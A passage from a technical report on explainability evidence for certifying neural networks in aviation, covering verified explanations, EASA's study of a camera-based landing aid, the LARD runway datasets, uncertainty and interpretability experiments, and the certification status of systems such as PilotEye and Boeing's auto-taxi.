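Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a network with five convolutional layers on colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME's main step took about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor and removed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels from the explanation, although the paper gives 241 for the complete procedure. The explanation therefore still contained more than half of the image, or about three quarters by the second figure. The guarantee covered only changes of up to 2 of 255 brightness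 steps in the removed pixels, which a person would hardly notice.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) explains why these sets become so large. When the verifier runs out of time on a feature, the standard method has to include it, even though it may be irrelevant. In the paper's example with nine features, the standard explanation included three, two of them only because of timeouts.

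Their alternative separates features for which the verifier found a change in the network's answer from features it could not decide. This made explanations usable on a network with about 230,000 ReLUs (functions that replace negative values with zero). For one handwritten digit, the first group covered only a small part of the image and pointed to a recognisable change into another digit. This group is easier to read but not sufficient by itself, because the guarantee also requires the undecided pixels to stay fixed.

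That network is large for this field, but its images have only 784 pixels. Formal explanations are much closer to practical use for models with few inputs. A climb-rate model with 12 inputs needs only 12 checks, and the result is short enough for an engineer to read. The explanation could also give ranges instead of exact values, for example that the prediction stays within 100 feet per minute for any mass between 60 and 64 tonnes. Marques-Silva describes similar extensions, including shorter explanations that allow a small probability of a different output.

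## What would the evidence for a camera-based landing aid contain?

Camera images from a landing aid have too many pixels for current formal explanation methods, so anyone seeking certification would have to combine several weaker kinds of evidence. EASA has examined one such system with its developer, the Swiss company Daedalean, and DEEL has published runway images that other researchers can use to experiment on similar systems. This work is enough to outline an explainability file and identify its gaps.

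### The system EASA studied

EASA and Daedalean examined the landing system in a joint project, CoDANN (Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks), whose report was published in 2020. A second, ten-month study developed the idea of learning assurance further, according to Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project*. EASA used the landing system as an example in its 2024 concept paper and also drew on a 2022 FAA report about flight tests.

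The system is for general aviation aircraft landing on hard-surface runways, in daylight and in weather good enough to fly by sight. Its only external sensor is a forward-looking camera. It works in four steps:

1. A neural network finds the runways in the image.
2. The pilot selects one, or the system takes it from the flight plan.
3. The system crops the image around that runway, and the network works out the runway's geometry.
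4. Conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from this geometry, smooths it over successive frames and displays how far the aircraft is from the correct glide path.

EASA classifies the system as AI Level 1A because it only gives the pilot extra information. In its example, EASA assumes that the system could contribute to failures up to Hazardous. On the scale for large aeroplanes, such failures normally require level B, but EASA's initial limits do not allow supervised learning at that level. A real applicant would therefore have to justify level C for the learned component, for example by showing that independent equipment would catch its errors. Connecting the guidance to an autopilot would raise the possible severity and probably the AI level too.

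### How EASA's example explains the system

EASA's example covers five of the 19 explainability objectives. (EASA did not intend its examples to be complete, only to check that the objectives are practical.)

For engineers, the paper proposes attribution maps, which could reveal that the network relies on unusual runway markings or on "adjacent objects". It does not describe any test of the maps themselves.

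The system records its inputs and outputs in real time for investigators, along with data from other sensors. If storage is limited, EASA would accept recording only the outputs, or only situations where the sensors disagree or uncertainty is high. With only the outputs, investigators would have no images to run through the system again.

The display shows pilots an enlarged view of the runway with the corners the system has detected. This is a good explanation because accurate corners imply accurate guidance. A pilot who sees a corner marked on the grass knows the guidance is wrong, without knowing anything about neural networks. EASA does not normally ask for special explanations at Level 1A, so the display exceeds its usual requirements.

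A pilot could easily miss a two-pixel error on the display, because a distant runway may be less than ten pixels wide and enlarging the picture adds no detail. The corners could also fit perfectly on the wrong one of two parallel runways. A wider view that includes the name of the selected runway would help with the second problem.

EASA's answer to EXP-17, on valid explanations, is that the system estimates its own uncertainty. But that estimate indicates how far off the position may be, not whether the explanation is true. An applicant could better argue that the explanation is valid because the system is designed to show the pilot the same corners that the software uses. Engineers could check this by feeding in displaced corners and confirming that the picture and the guidance both change accordingly.

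When uncertainty is high or the image is unlike the training data, the system disables its outputs. EASA considers that learning assurance and explainability can be fully covered in this example, so it adds no separate layer of protection.

### How DEEL makes its runway images

Daedalean has not published its network or training images, so outside researchers mostly use LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection). Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) made the first version with support from DEEL. They entered the coordinates of each runway's four corners by hand. A program then chose aircraft positions and angles within a realistic approach, and Google Earth Studio drew the view from each. The program can calculate where the corners appear in each picture from the positions of the camera and the runway, so the coordinates only have to be entered once to label any number of images.

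The training set has 14,433 synthetic images but only 32 runways, at 16 airports. The test set has 79 other runways, at 40 airports, plus 103 hand-labelled frames from videos of real landings. Later releases contain more real pictures. For the main task, the runway must be fully visible in clear daylight.

The small number of airports matters more than the large number of images. A road beside one training runway could appear in about 450 pictures, giving a network many chances to learn the road. The number of airports also limits testing. If a fault depends on an airport's surroundings and a detector passes at all 40 test airports, engineers can claim with 95% confidence only that the fault affects fewer than about 7% of airports. Even that claim assumes the 40 are a random sample of the airports the aircraft will use.

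*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) expanded the dataset to about 110,000 images from 260 airports, half of them reserved for testing. The team generated images of the same approaches with five tools, including two flight simulators. Each tool places runways slightly differently, sometimes by several metres, so the team had to measure the runway corners separately for each tool. The new images still show only good weather, although the simulators could add clouds and darkness.

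### What experiments on LARD have found

Bougacha and colleagues found that a detector trained only on images from the X-Plane simulator did well on X-Plane images but poorly on all the others. Detectors trained on all five sources did best on average. An applicant who trains and tests on one simulator could therefore get excellent results that are a poor guide to performance on real flights.

The team also tested runways just outside the operational design domain (ODD), for example with the aircraft slightly too far to one side. A detector whose training targets were all inside the ODD still found 4,632 of the 8,178 runways just outside it. A detection therefore does not show that the aircraft is within the ODD, so the system needs a separate check for that.

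**Uncertainty.** The crop in step 3 has to contain the whole runway, because the position estimate becomes unreliable with fewer than three visible corners. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues tested two detectors that scored 97% and 98% on the usual measure of accuracy. When they counted only boxes that enclosed the whole runway, the scores fell to about 1%.

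They then used conformal prediction to enlarge the boxes, aiming to enclose the runway at least 70% of the time. Because a box has four sides, they allowed each side a quarter of the permitted 30% error. The enlarged boxes enclosed the runway in 74% to 77% of cases, and the stricter scores rose to between 53% and 57%. The sides moved by an average of only 7 to 12 pixels.

An error rate of 30% is far too high for landing guidance. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, the same method would need about 400,000 independent calibration images, more than three times as many as LARD 2.0 contains.

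Other researchers have estimated uncertainty for the corners. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) reports typical corner errors of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels on cropped LARD images, using networks that can run in real time on a laptop. The system also checks whether the predicted corners are geometrically consistent with one another.

**Explanation.** Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to EASA's objectives, reported in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*. They trained a network to locate runway corners and broke down its internal activations into 512 patterns, much as a sparse autoencoder does. Their images came from four of the LARD 2.0 sources. They classed a pattern as content, such as a runway edge, if it was active about equally often in all four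 sources, and as style, such as the colours of a particular satellite map, if it was concentrated in one or two.

By their measure, content accounted for 82% of the total in the network's final step. A second network, which was not pretrained on other images, scored 80%, a statistically indistinguishable result. But its median error was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first. The content score therefore can't show which network is more accurate. Valentin and colleagues also warn that errors above two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres, mainly along the approach.

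They also built a monitor that checks whether the patterns the network needs are present. Using 34 of the 512 patterns, it ranks a random picture with a runway above a random picture without one 96% of the time. The test did not measure whether the monitor detects badly placed corners when the picture contains a runway.

Bougacha and colleagues cite another study, BE-LIME, on explaining detectors trained on LARD.

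### An explainability file for the landing aid

The table illustrates what an applicant could assemble and is not a file that EASA has accepted. The objectives are EASA's. The questions, methods and tests are suggestions, and the last column names any published work behind them. "Partial" means some published evidence exists but an important test does not, and "missing" means neither EASA's example nor the LARD experiments supply any evidence.

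| Objectives | Person served | Question | Possible method | Test of the answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 and 02, people and needs | Engineer, authority, investigator | Who needs to know what? | A list of roles, expertise and questions | People with the stated background use a sample explanation | Missing |
| EXP-03, explanation methods | Engineer, authority | Does the network use the runway or its surroundings? | HSIC maps for corner positions, CRAFT concepts | Cover the suspected feature; plant faults in copies of the network | Partial: maps in EASA's example, content score from Valentin and colleagues |
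| EXP-04 and 07, confidence | Engineer, pilot | How far off could the corners be? | Predicted uncertainty, conformal prediction | Compare stated and actual errors at new airports, by distance and light | Partial: Zouzou and colleagues, at a 30% error rate |
| EXP-05, inputs | Engineer, pilot | Is this approach within the ODD? | Limits on position, time and brightness; detection of unfamiliar images | Missed and false alerts on both sides of each limit | Partial: boundary images from Bougacha and colleagues |
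| EXP-06, outputs | Engineer, pilot | Could these corners belong to the selected runway? | Geometric check, comparison with satellite navigation | Displace the corners by known amounts | Partial: published geometric checks |
| EXP-08 and 09, recording | Investigator | What did the network receive, and what did the pilot see? | Record images, outputs, alerts and software version | An outsider explains a staged incident | Partial: recording in EASA's example, but no rehearsal |
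| EXP-10 to 16, explanation in flight | Pilot | Are the corners on the right runway? | Enlarged view with corners and runway name | Pilots try to spot wrong guidance, with and without the view | Partial: a prototype display in EASA's example |
| EXP-17, validity | Pilot, authority | Does the picture show what the guidance is based on? | Display the corners used in the calculation | Displace them and check the picture and guidance | Partial: the design supports it |
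| EXP-18 and 19, alerts and training | Pilot | What should I do if the guidance disappears? | Disable the output, train a go-around | Simulator sessions with guidance lost at different heights | Partial: automatic disabling in EASA's example |

No row is complete, so EASA's view that the objectives can be fully covered is optimistic for a real product. The missing work is mostly testing. Several tests, such as displacing the corners or covering part of an image, would take engineers days or weeks. The pilot trials and the staged incident would take longer, but neither requires a new explanation method.

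### A detector that relies on a road

Suppose a network learns from a few training airports that the runway lies 150 metres to the right of a main road. At a new airport, the distance is 250 metres, so the network places all four runway corners too far to the left. The table shows how this invented fault would affect each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Would it reveal the fault? |
|---|---|
| Accuracy at the training airports | No, because the road helps the network there |
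| Accuracy at new airports | Yes, if the test set includes a misleading road, but not the cause |
| Input monitor | No, because the approach is within the ODD |
| Confidence | Not reliably, because the network may be confident |
| Geometric check of the corners | No, if all four corners move together and keep their shape |
| Content score | Probably not |
| Comparison with satellite navigation | Yes, at the new airport |
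| Attribution map of the corner position | Probably, as a bright area along the road |
| Covering the road | Yes, and it confirms the cause |
| Enlarged view for the pilot | Yes, if the pilot looks and the error is large enough |

The content score would probably miss the fault. The same road is likely to be visible in all four image sources, so a pattern that responds to the road would look like content. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and give clear skies as an example of something all four sources could share. Their method is better suited to finding a network that relies on the look of a particular simulator.

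Engineers could find the fault before the aircraft flies by combining two of the methods. First, they would calculate maps for a few hundred frames from each training airport. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* suggests averaging maps to see what a detector generally uses. If the engineers line up the images on the runway before averaging, the average for each airport would show the road more clearly than single maps.

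They would then cover the road with grass in the image and measure how far the corners move. They also need a comparison, such as replacing an equally large patch of field on the other side of the runway. If the corners move by 12 pixels in the first case and half a pixel in the second, the network is using the road. If they move by 12 pixels in both, it may just be reacting badly to edited images.

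Retraining the network with images from more airports, or with the road removed from some of the images, might correct the fault. The engineers would have to repeat the experiment on the retrained network, since it could have learned to use a taxiway instead.

If nobody finds the fault in time, the investigation will depend on what the recorder stored. A recorder that starts when the network's output differs from satellite navigation would capture the error, but one that starts only when the network's uncertainty is high might store nothing, because the uncertainty was low.

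### Are any real systems this far along?

A traffic detector may be the first onboard machine-learning system to gain approval. Daedalean and the American avionics company Avidyne developed PilotEye, which uses cameras to find other aircraft, including gliders that send no electronic signal. Hughes (2023) reported in *The AI co-pilots set to feature on general aviation aircraft first* that Avidyne was aiming for FAA certification that year, with EASA validating it in parallel. AIN (2024) reported that Daedalean expected certification by the end of 2024 or early 2025.

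By June 2025, the authorities had completed two of four audits, and AIN (2025) gave the end of that year as the expected date. Both PilotEye and its helicopter version, Ailumina Vista, were to meet level C. According to an earlier AIN article (2025), Daedalean had applied to EASA for a supplemental type certificate for the helicopter version. This certificate approves a change to an existing aircraft type. In October 2025, AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, still described PilotEye as undergoing certification.

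CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, thought an AI-based traffic detector could be certified early in 2026. The report does not name the product, but PilotEye fits the description. No approval has been confirmed for the detector or for the runway overrun alerting that Dubois expected to come first, so applicants can't yet treat either as a precedent.

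The explanation that PilotEye will give crews is also unconfirmed. A traffic detector may need to explain very little, because a pilot who knows where to look can often see the other aircraft. An aircraft that the system misses is a harder case, because there is no output to explain. This is one reason PilotEye supplements existing traffic-avoidance systems rather than replacing them.

Boeing's experimental auto-taxi system must provide more explanation. It listens to the controller's taxi instructions, reads them back, plans a route and drives the aircraft along it, avoiding obstacles. EASA's paper classifies it as Level 2A. The crew sees the planned route and must approve it before the aircraft moves. Boeing's design also requires the system to tell the pilot its intent, goals, constraints and assessment of the situation in real time. Pilots can also request explanations, and maintenance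 staff get a more detailed log.

The readback is an exception, because the system transmits it to the controller without the crew's prior approval. If the system has transcribed the instruction wrongly, the crew has to notice from the radio call or the displayed route. Displaying the recognised words next to the route would make such a mistake easier to spot.

EASA's account of the auto-taxi system stops after the system's classification, so it does not apply EXP-01 to EXP-19 or report any test of the explanations. Boeing presented the study on 28 August 2025, according to an EASA agenda (2025).

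On the same day, Lufthansa Group presented a study of a troubleshooting assistant based on a large language model. The agenda lists only the title and speakers, so it is unclear how the assistant explains its advice. If it is for maintenance engineers, the most useful explanation would probably be the exact passage of the maintenance manual behind each suggestion. Engineers could then check the passage, and Lufthansa could measure how often it supports the advice.
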